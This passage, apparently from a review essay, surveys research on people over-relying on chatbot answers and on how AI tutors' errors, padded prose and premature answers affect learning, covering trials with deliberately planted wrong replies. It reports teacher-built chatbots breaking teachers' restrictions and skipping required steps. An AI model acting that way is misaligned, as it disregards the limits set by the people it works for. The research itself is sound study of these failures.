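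This result comes from a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that consistently worded its answers this way. Such an assistant might do better in practice, because people who noticed that "not sure" often came before an error would have a reason to pay attention to it.

The matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Few of them knew the subjects well, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. Such wording is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or leave the question blank.

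Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce new errors. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A model's expressions of doubt should be based on a measure of its confidence, and inventing a reason for doubt may be worse than giving no reason.

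Shaw and Nave recommend displaying confidence scores but didn't test them, and Steyvers and colleagues tested three phrases rather than numbers. A score could in principle give readers more detail than the phrases. The score would need to come from a calibrated source, such as a corrected internal probability, not from inflated figures like those Moon's models generated as text.

### Rewards, feedback and checking

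Some remedies try to change the reader's effort instead of the text. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. It also followed 92.2% of the assistant's right answers, compared with 87.6% in the other group.

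The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback had more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback, paying 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and leaving "I don't know" at zero. Among people with AI advice, the share of right answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points (from 10% to 17% in Study 2). These people also declined to answer slightly more often, but still at most 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for people without AI. At those rates, someone in Study 2 would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and 8 cents without it.

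Feedback probably matters a good deal, but it is hard to provide outside an experiment because applications usually have no way to identify wrong answers. If they did, they could correct those answers instead. The exceptions include practice questions with known answers and tasks with a visible result, such as a program that crashes.

People can also check answers themselves, but fact-checking tools can help only those who use them. Yazan and colleagues gave people such tools and found that reliance persisted. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended mainly on the person. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although they may have been more careful in the first place. According to McVerry's report on Liao and Sundar's study, however, verification tools can make people more sceptical.

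Links to sources don't guarantee that readers will check them. Møller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and Aral in which reference links increased people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or hallucinated. In that study, links meant for verification served as another sign of authority.

### When it is rational to rely on a chatbot

One objection to calling all this overreliance is that following an assistant that is usually right is sensible, even if it is occasionally wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational.

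The simplest case is a person who can't tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the person alone is right 60% of the time, following every answer makes the person right 95% of the time. The person should follow the assistant whenever it is more accurate than they are.

Real people follow only some of the advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 71.0% with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice. If the assistant is right a share r of the time and people behave in the same way, their accuracy will be

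> 71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

When r is above 14.3/39.5, or about 36%, this is higher than the 45.8% that people got without the assistant. The same calculation for the third experiment shows how the break-even point depends on effort.

| Group | Without assistant | With right advice | With wrong advice | Access helps if the assistant is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
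| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

People who try harder do better alone, so an assistant must be more accurate to help them. Even so, the 53% threshold is low for puzzles like these. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, participants in the first experiment would have got about 67% of the puzzles right, because they consulted it on only half of them. If they had always followed it, they would have got 90% right. At that accuracy, they would have lost more by relying on the assistant too little than too much.

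Indiscriminate scepticism can also make results worse. Suppose someone asks the 95%-accurate assistant 100 questions, rejects 80% of its wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones, and then gets 60% of the rejected questions right unaided. They keep 85.5 right answers and add 8.1, for a total of 93.6, which is less than the 95 they would get by accepting every answer. If they instead look up the rejected questions in a source that is right 98% of the time, the total is 98.7, so scepticism helps most when it leads to a check.

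The argument for deferring to an assistant is weaker when people can see which questions are risky. An assistant that is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 59% of the time on the rest is still right 95% of the time overall. A person with an 80% chance of knowing the answer to one of the risky questions should trust their own memory. But when the assistant words every answer with the same confidence, people have difficulty telling which questions those are.

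High average accuracy also doesn't justify trusting unchecked answers when errors do serious harm. The threshold rule for when a model should answer applies to readers too. If a wrong answer does 30 times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on an unchecked answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 30/31, or about 97%, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time isn't reliable enough.

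In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people given a model's advice were less likely to answer "I don't know". This may have been sensible delegation, since whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it wasn't, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone used to a chatbot that gets most film questions right had some reason to believe this one. The experiments show that people couldn't detect these errors and that the advice was enough to override some correct answers, but not that people would have been wise to ignore it.

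### From faulty advice to today's models

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on most questions. It was nearly always wrong in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and in over 90% of cases in the last round of the video experiment. The drops in accuracy therefore don't show how much chatbots affect people's accuracy in ordinary use. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they will accept 40 wrong answers per 100 questions from an assistant that is wrong half the time, and 4 from one that is wrong 5% of the time.

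The acceptance rate may carry over better. It could even rise, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. In the example above, people who accepted every wrong answer would still adopt only 5 errors per 100 questions. Better models should therefore reduce the total, even if each error becomes harder to catch.

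The type of error also matters. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and Møller and colleagues instructed their assistant to be plausible. Steyvers and colleagues used errors that models made without such instructions, and people were poor at detecting those too, but the models are now old. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were often right, but all three failed to identify the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT's answer was that she was most associated with a scooter. Claude's answer was a 2016 Toyota Auris, credited to a database of cars in films. A reader would have to look up the film to discover that this is wrong, so errors by newer models can be at least as convincing as those in the experiments.

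The participants were mostly paid volunteers answering questions that did not affect their lives. People may be more careful with a tax return or a diagnosis, as the effect of small payments suggests. They may also be less careful at the end of a working day.

Each of these experiments also tracks people's responses to errors only briefly. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust in AI grows or fades with experience. They cite earlier research in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but people can react this way only if they notice the mistake. In the video experiment, the assistant gave two rounds of good answers before the bad ones, and people's confidence didn't fall when the deceptive answers began. Repeated surveys could show how reported trust changes over months or years, but people who report trusting chatbots less may still copy answers without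 checking them.

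## What errors and empty prose do to learners

Learners ask about things they don't yet know, so they have little to check an answer against. A statistician may see that an explanation of a confidence interval is wrong, but a student new to the term can judge only whether it sounds right. Some training in the subject may not be enough to catch errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex clinical cases.

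Errors in feedback can do more harm when students are unlikely to notice them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing ones. Feedback on a question about dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish. That might waste a student's time, but a well-worded but wrong explanation of a statistical concept can teach the student something false. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that feedback harms students particularly when it calls a wrong answer right, because they are less likely to detect the mistake.

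A right answer can also come with a bad explanation. In *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, Liu, Lu and Wei gave six reasoning models 50 multiple-choice questions about books on the Chinese school curriculum. OpenAI's o1 chose the right option 36 times, but in 22 of those cases its written reasoning contained a hallucination. A pupil who only checked the answers against a key would have missed the hallucinations in all 22. The model dates from 2024, so the rate may not hold for current models.

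### What students say they notice

In late 2025, 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university told Shoufan and Esmaeil in their own words what hallucinations they had seen, how they identify them and why they think models hallucinate. The researchers sorted the comments into themes.

Of the 87 comments about particular problems, nearly a quarter were about wrong or nonexistent sources. Invented information was the second most common problem. One student asked for a scientist's biography and found that some of the dates and achievements were made up. Another 14% of the comments were about answers that were incomplete, irrelevant or too general. The researchers count these answers as hallucinations, but many sound more like empty text.

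Students can report only the errors they find, so these shares don't show which errors are most common. Anyone can check a reference by looking it up or test code by running it. Flaws in an argument are harder to see, and Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that many go unnoticed.

Just over half of the 96 usable comments on detection described judging an answer while reading it, such as noticing that it "doesn't make sense". Nearly a fifth of these mentioned answers that were trivial, irrelevant, too long or too general. One student was suspicious of "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Zhang and colleagues found that verbose answers to short factual questions were less accurate on average, so padding has some value as a warning, but it doesn't help readers spot a short, confident error.

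The other comments described checks. About 70% of these used something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a textbook or a test run of the code. The remaining 30% used the same chatbot, for example by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed. Asking again can expose a guess, but not an error that the model repeats. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times. It chose the same wrong option every time on two of them.

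Many students correctly explained that a model predicts likely words. Others thought it searches an internal database and makes something up when it finds no match. One blamed errors in the program's code, and another thought hallucination occurs "when tokens get very large". The database idea is understandable, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but it could lead a student to expect that more complete data would end hallucination. Models also get facts wrong that they can state correctly when asked directly.

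The study relies on what students remembered and chose to write. It didn't test whether they could spot a hallucination, and they could have looked up their explanations before submitting them.

### Learning from a chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying, so that they knew which answers were wrong and could measure the harm. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could also use an online textbook and search engines. They could report problems with a button under every response, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

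According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the gap of roughly 35 points suggests that most were misled.

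Learners who knew less about statistics beforehand lost more, as did women. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors, while people who trusted the chatbot less reported more of them. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor rule for someone who knows little or has the wrong idea.

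The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the results depend less on the model's age than most findings about chatbots do, but a current AI tutor would make such errors less often. If it taught 2% of topics wrongly and learners lost 35 points on each, the average loss across the course would be 0.7 points. A student could still finish with a false idea about something that later lessons build on.

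*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a trial presented at the same 2025 conference, Learning at Scale, found something quite different. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback from a language model that was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. Learners answered the same questions before and after, and the researchers compared how much each group improved.

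Learners whose feedback was always right and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than those who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the tasks and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed a problem with the feedback and thought harder about the tasks. The ratings fit this explanation, since people who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly affect how much the feedback helped.

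The group with half-wrong feedback most resembles users of a real chatbot, and the researchers report no significant improvement for it. With only about 63 people per group, this doesn't prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, but it is plausible. Learners can soon discount a tutor that is always wrong, but they have good reason to believe the next answer from one that is often right. That could also explain why Li and colleagues found so much harm. The mathematics trial used the same questions before and after, so its results don't establish whether learners could solve new problems. These two trials come closest to repeating the same experiment, and their results disagree.

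### When students catch the errors

Deutsch and Oca found that students were far better at detecting errors by a newer model. They showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to questions on mechanics, electricity and magnetism, and asked whether each was correct. Two of the four were wrong.

| Solution | Actually correct? | Students who judged it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | No | 36 of 38 |
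| Mechanics 2 | Yes | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | No | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Yes | 26 of 38 |

The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but also 21% of the right ones. At that rate, they would reject more right solutions from a more accurate tutor, which would hurt their learning unless they went on to check what they had rejected. They also had advantages that people using a chatbot to learn a new topic usually lack. All had taken or were taking a relevant course, and the survey told them to look for errors.

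Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate at judging the solutions, with a correlation of −0.36. Heavy use might make people less critical, but weaker students might also use AI more. A sample of 38 people who each judged four solutions isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Li, Song and colleagues followed up their statistics study with *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), which found that people detected more errors involving faulty logic when the chatbot wrote less. They didn't consult other resources more often, so the shorter answers probably made the faults easier to see. People adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed doubt, but the effects on learning were mixed.

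A general warning that AI can make mistakes can change learners' behaviour without any visible benefit. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo who practised algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some read that Maddox could make mistakes, and the rest read only that they should pay attention to his messages. The hints were fixed and contained no errors. The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but their error rate was about the same.

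Perhaps the pupils asked for more help from a tutor that might be wrong because they wanted another hint to check the first, or because they had become less sure of themselves. The experiment can't show whether a warning protects anyone, because there was nothing to protect them from. The researchers also got no usable results on learning because classes were cancelled.

### Whether finding errors improves learning

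Errors can be useful teaching material. Nagashima and colleagues cite earlier classroom research in which students who worked with incorrect solutions understood algebra better than students who saw only correct ones. But a student asked to correct a solution knows that something in it is wrong, while a chatbot's user isn't told when an answer is wrong. The research therefore supports exercises built around known errors, but not leaving errors in a chatbot tutor's answers for students to find.

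Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, tested such an exercise in a university algorithms course with 220 students. For half of the term, one group got a ChatGPT-4o solution to one of the four exercises in each homework set and evaluated its algorithm and proof, while the other group solved that exercise themselves. The groups swapped after the midterm exam.

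The two groups averaged 60.7 and 61.8 out of 101 on the midterm, a difference well within chance. The final exam is a weaker comparison because both groups had done both kinds of work by then. Most students (77%) said the activity hadn't changed how they studied.

Evaluating AI solutions may still be useful. The comparison group solved a problem, which is itself good practice, so the two activities may have taught about equally well. Students also had little exposure to the new activity, and a midterm question designed to match it was so hard that the median score in both groups was zero. Dickey and colleagues think that students may need to repair the faulty solution and reflect on it as well as criticise it. Repeating the study with a current model would require harder exercises, because GPT-4o made plausible mistakes more readily than its successors would.

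### When the answers are right

A chatbot can also hinder learning even when everything it writes is true. If it selects the facts, connects them and writes the explanation, the student doesn't practice doing so. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, in which those who learned from a model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who followed links from a web search.

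Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes experiments in which people researched a topic with ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote less informative advice. The difference remained when both groups received the same facts, so missing or false information can't be the whole explanation. The result held across all seven experiments, which makes it the most replicated finding here, although all seven came from one research project.

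Participants in these experiments reported that their knowledge was shallower, so the results don't show that chatbots make people think they have learned more than they have. In the statistics study by Li and colleagues, undetected errors lowered both learners' results and their belief in their own ability, so those learners didn't feel falsely competent either.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured both how much people learned and how much they felt they had learned, and the results mostly favour AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing tool CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI, mainly through a GPT-4o account, and the rest could use only non-AI resources. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards and another about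 a week later.

Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the gain was still 5.1 points. Yet after the session both groups rated their knowledge at roughly 4.8 out of 10, even though the students with AI had learned more.

After the second test, the researchers also asked students how much AI had helped, or would have helped. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. Students who had not been allowed to use it had to imagine the benefit, and they estimated 25.2 points.

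The gain comes with caveats. Students who had been allowed AI while studying were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules, which the researchers estimate could explain up to a third of the improvement on the first test. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. Everyone studied for about the same time, whereas students at home often use AI to finish sooner. The trial took place at one selective college with a model from 2024.

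The web search experiments found a loss with AI compared with search, while this trial found a gain over students who could search. One possible reason is that every student in the trial had an introductory text and had to write an argumentative essay, so AI couldn't easily replace all contact with the material. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

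### Finished prose in place of thinking

The average gain covers students who used AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify 49% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The table shows how each group compared with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Had AI do the work | Worked with AI |
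|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI | +0.54 | +0.05 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| First test | +0.33 | +0.44 |
| Test a week later | +0.19 | +0.29 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays, but a week later they were no better at writing one. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have already been keener to learn. The groups were also small (about 23 and 35 people), and none of the effects measured a week later is clearly different from zero.

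Other trials that Contractor and Reyes cite had similar results. In a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues, AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mainly among students who finished unusually fast with high marks. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Better work done with AI is therefore weak evidence of learning. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which those with access to ChatGPT produced better and more coherent work. The same caution applies to this result, because the students did the work with the chatbot. OpenAI also took part in the research.

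In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, essays written with access to AI had shorter sentences than those written without it and were only slightly longer, a difference in length that could be due to chance. The two groups of essays scored about the same for evidence. These results don't support the common complaint that students use AI to submit long, padded text. However, the trial didn't measure how much content an essay had for its length, so it could have missed some padding.

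There is little direct evidence on how teachers grade padded essays, but two studies suggest that grading them would be difficult. The professional editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues hardly agreed on which texts were slop, although they agreed better on which ones said little for their length. A grading scheme can also give a text marks for avoiding faults. Contractor and Reyes had essays scored out of ten for accuracy, evidence, relevance, organisation and style. A hypothetical essay on carbon capture that says the technology "faces a range of complex challenges" without naming any might get 8 for accuracy because nothing in it is false, 8 each for organisation and style, 6 for relevance and 2 for evidence. Its average would be 6.4, almost the same as the 6.45 that real students averaged without AI.

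Software that detects AI writing doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates who wrote a text and doesn't check what the text says. The detector in the trial flagged 54% of the text from students who had AI do the work and 21% from those who worked with it. It also flagged 13% of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI, though only 2% of those students admitted using it. Some may have used it secretly or copied AI-written text from the web, and the detector may have been wrong about others. A teacher who saw only the score couldn't distinguish these cases.

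## Designing AI tutors and coursework around these failures

An AI tutor can hold back learning by giving a wrong answer or by giving the right one before the student has tried. Designers can change the information the model works from, limit what it writes, or have a person check its output. Teachers can also set work that requires students to do the checking. Some of these designs have been tested in learning trials, while others rest on argument or on studies that did not measure learning.

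| When it acts | Design | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Giving the model worked solutions and common mistakes | A learning trial, but only in combination with hints |
| During the answer | Questions or hints in place of full solutions | Learning trials, with results from no gain to a modest one |
| During the answer | Short turns and stated uncertainty | Better detection of errors, with mixed effects on learning |
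| After the answer | A human tutor who approves every message | A learning trial |
| After the answer | Teachers who read the chat logs | Argument |
| In coursework | Finding the errors in AI answers | A learning trial, with no clear gain over ordinary exercises |
| In coursework | Hidden false replies | Students' own reports |
| In coursework | Shortening AI text | Argument |

### Giving the tutor solutions in advance

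*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam on very similar problems without books, notes or laptops.

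Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. That prompt contained the solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full solution. For each tool, the score below is the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect.

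| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and didn't lower exam scores, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor users believed they had done better on the exam, and GPT Base users didn't notice they had done worse.

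Bastani and colleagues also asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, with reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%. If these errors had misled students, exam scores should have fallen most on problems like the ones GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors and concluded that students were mainly copying answers. The chat logs support this conclusion, since the most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

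Their figures suggest that errors may also have done some harm, though. At GPT Base's average error rates, the estimates attribute about 2 points of the exam loss to its mistakes and 3.5 points to having the chatbot at all, even for problems it always solved. Both estimates are imprecise. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but students could copy its answers just as easily.

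GPT Tutor had both the solutions and an instruction to give hints, so the experiment can't show how much the solutions alone helped. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* cites a 2024 finding that AI feedback can contain substantial errors even when the model has the correct solution.

A model can also write the help before the lesson, so that a teacher can check every word. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. The difference between the two kinds of help wasn't significant, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT's help was better.

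### Questions in place of explanations

GPT Tutor waited for students to ask for help. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested a tutor that started the conversation itself. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. One problem describes a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Everyone attempted three problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

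- the correct equation
- the equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same explanation, plus two or three sentences by a language model about any error the person had made
- a chat with a tutor that knew the solution but withheld it and asked guiding questions

People in the last group corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read either kind of explanation. Before collecting data, Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would not help. The group also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long.

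Explanations of a person's own error did no better than general explanations, and neither kind did reliably better than the correct equation alone. This weakens the case for tutors that respond to every mistake with a paragraph, even an accurate one.

The extra time makes the benefit harder to interpret, because the other groups might have caught up if they had spent that time on more problems. The trial didn't test this. The participants were also paid adults who took the test in the same session, so the result may not carry over to a school term.

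Students may never see an AI tutor's questions if it waits for them to start the conversation. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Similar use of Khan Academy without the AI produces a gain of about 0.10, and human tutoring produces a gain of 0.32.

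Short turns and expressions of doubt have less direct support. In the follow-up study by Li, Song and colleagues, they helped learners avoid errors but didn't clearly improve learning. A tutor that has the teacher's solution has little reason to sound unsure of the answer. But it can't observe what the student is thinking, so it may be more useful to express doubt about that, by asking how the student got a result instead of guessing.

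### A human tutor who approves each message

The strictest check is to have a person read every message before the student does. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi tried this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. Its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception, and instructions to write short sentences, ask one question at a time and withhold the answer.

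When students got a question wrong, some received a hint written in advance. The others chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor could approve, edit or replace. These are the estimated success rates:

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
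| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students had to answer a question on a new topic. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Its lead over written hints is much clearer. Both results are for LearnLM and its supervisor together, so they don't show how well LearnLM would teach alone.

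Supervisors accepted 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without changes. The LearnLM team reports five factual errors, or about 0.1% of drafts, and no harmful content. But the review that found the errors covered only the 926 drafts that supervisors had changed. It would not have counted errors that supervisors missed and approved, so 0.1% is better read as a minimum.

In one of the five, the student had chosen "Impossible", but the model wrote that they had chosen "Certain". A worked solution can't prevent that kind of mistake, because the error is about the student and not the mathematics.

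The most common reason for edits was pacing (44.3%), because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of edits improved factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5% changed the tone. Most edits had nothing to do with false statements. A tutor that asks questions can therefore still fail by asking too many.

To estimate the cost, the team ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played students. Supervised sessions took longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, but tutors could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. The estimated cost fell from £1.00 to £0.86 a session, a saving of 14%. The model accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86, and the supervisor's time for nearly all the rest. A school could therefore save much more by removing the supervisor, but this trial can't show how that would affect students.

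Reading a sample of conversations afterwards would take less work. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recommends that primary teachers check a chatbot's mathematics and review the logs for the quality of pupils' thinking. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial. Reviewing logs happens too late to stop an error, but the teacher can correct it in the next lesson.

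### How teacher-made chatbots fail

Many teachers already build chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language, and nobody approves each reply. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 such chatbots, along with each chatbot's instructions. The teachers worked in higher education and mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The analysis covers 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of the chatbots.

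The researchers defined 29 kinds of failure in four groups. Factual failures include wrong content and breaking the teacher's restrictions. In workflow failures, the conversation goes wrong, for example because the chatbot skips a step. In diagnostic failures, the chatbot misreads what the student knows or needs, and in pedagogical failures, it teaches poorly, for example by giving the answer too soon. The researchers compared a language model's labels with their own on a sample of 45 conversations, then used the model to label the conversations in the study.

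They then wrote a "harness", a set of extra instructions added to the teacher's own. It makes the chatbot introduce itself, keeps a list of the steps the teacher requires, and adds a prompt for each of the six most common failures. To test it, they had 200 college students play the intended users of ten chatbots, half with the harness and half without. The table shows the share of conversations with each failure.

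| Failure | Real use | Test without harness | Test with harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Didn't explain its role | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave too much information | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke the teacher's restrictions | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
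| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Gave too much guidance | 5.7% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. Fact-checking would not catch a reply that correctly solves the student's homework when the teacher had told the chatbot not to. The counts don't measure harm, and one false formula may do more damage than several missing introductions. The figure for incorrect content is also uncertain, because at a rate of 10% the sample of 45 conversations would contain only four or five cases, too few to show how well the model recognises false statements.

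The harness cut the average number of target failures per conversation from 1.41 to 0.49. It worked best on overload, a problem close to verbosity in which the learner gets too much text, even if the text has content. Early answers became more common, though with 100 people in each group the rise could be due to chance. Liu, Xiao and colleagues suspect that a chatbot told to ask fewer questions gives answers sooner. Given the results of the Turkish experiment, that would be a bad trade. The researchers didn't measure learning.

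### One problem with two tutors

One of the Turkish practice problems asks for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Its slope is 2/3, so the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The teachers' notes warn that students may take the slope to be 2, the number in front of x. Suppose a student makes that mistake and asks what to do next. A poor tutor might reply as follows (both replies are invented):

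> Great start! Parallel lines are a fascinating topic with many real-world applications. Since the slope is 2, we have y − 3 = 2(x + 2), so the answer is y = 2x + 7. Does that make sense, and would you like to try another one?

An improved tutor writes much less:

> The slope isn't 2. What do you get if you rearrange 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 so that y is alone on one side?

If the student replies that y = (2/3)x + 5/3, the tutor confirms the slope of 2/3 and asks for the line with that slope through (−2, 3). Once the student has the right equation, the tutor asks the student to check it, then ends the session.

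| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains the solution and the note about the slope | The tutor accepts a false statement and builds on it |
| The sentence about real-world applications goes | Empty text |
| The tutor asks for the next step and withholds the answer | The student copies without learning |
| Each message has one question | Overload |
| The session ends after the check | Questions that outlast the student's patience |

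The wrong line, y = 2x + 7, passes through (−2, 3), because 2 × (−2) + 7 = 3. A student who checks the answer only by substituting the point will accept it. The tutor should ask the student to check the slope as well, since the problem sets two conditions.

An AI tutor should express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its material. If a student asks whether a topic will be on Friday's exam, the tutor should say it doesn't know and suggest asking the teacher.

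### Planting false replies to teach checking

Students will also use chatbots not designed for teaching, so some educators try to teach students to expect errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers, aged about 8 to 18, built and tested their own chatbots. The software sometimes replaced a chatbot's reply with one that was just as fluent but materially wrong.

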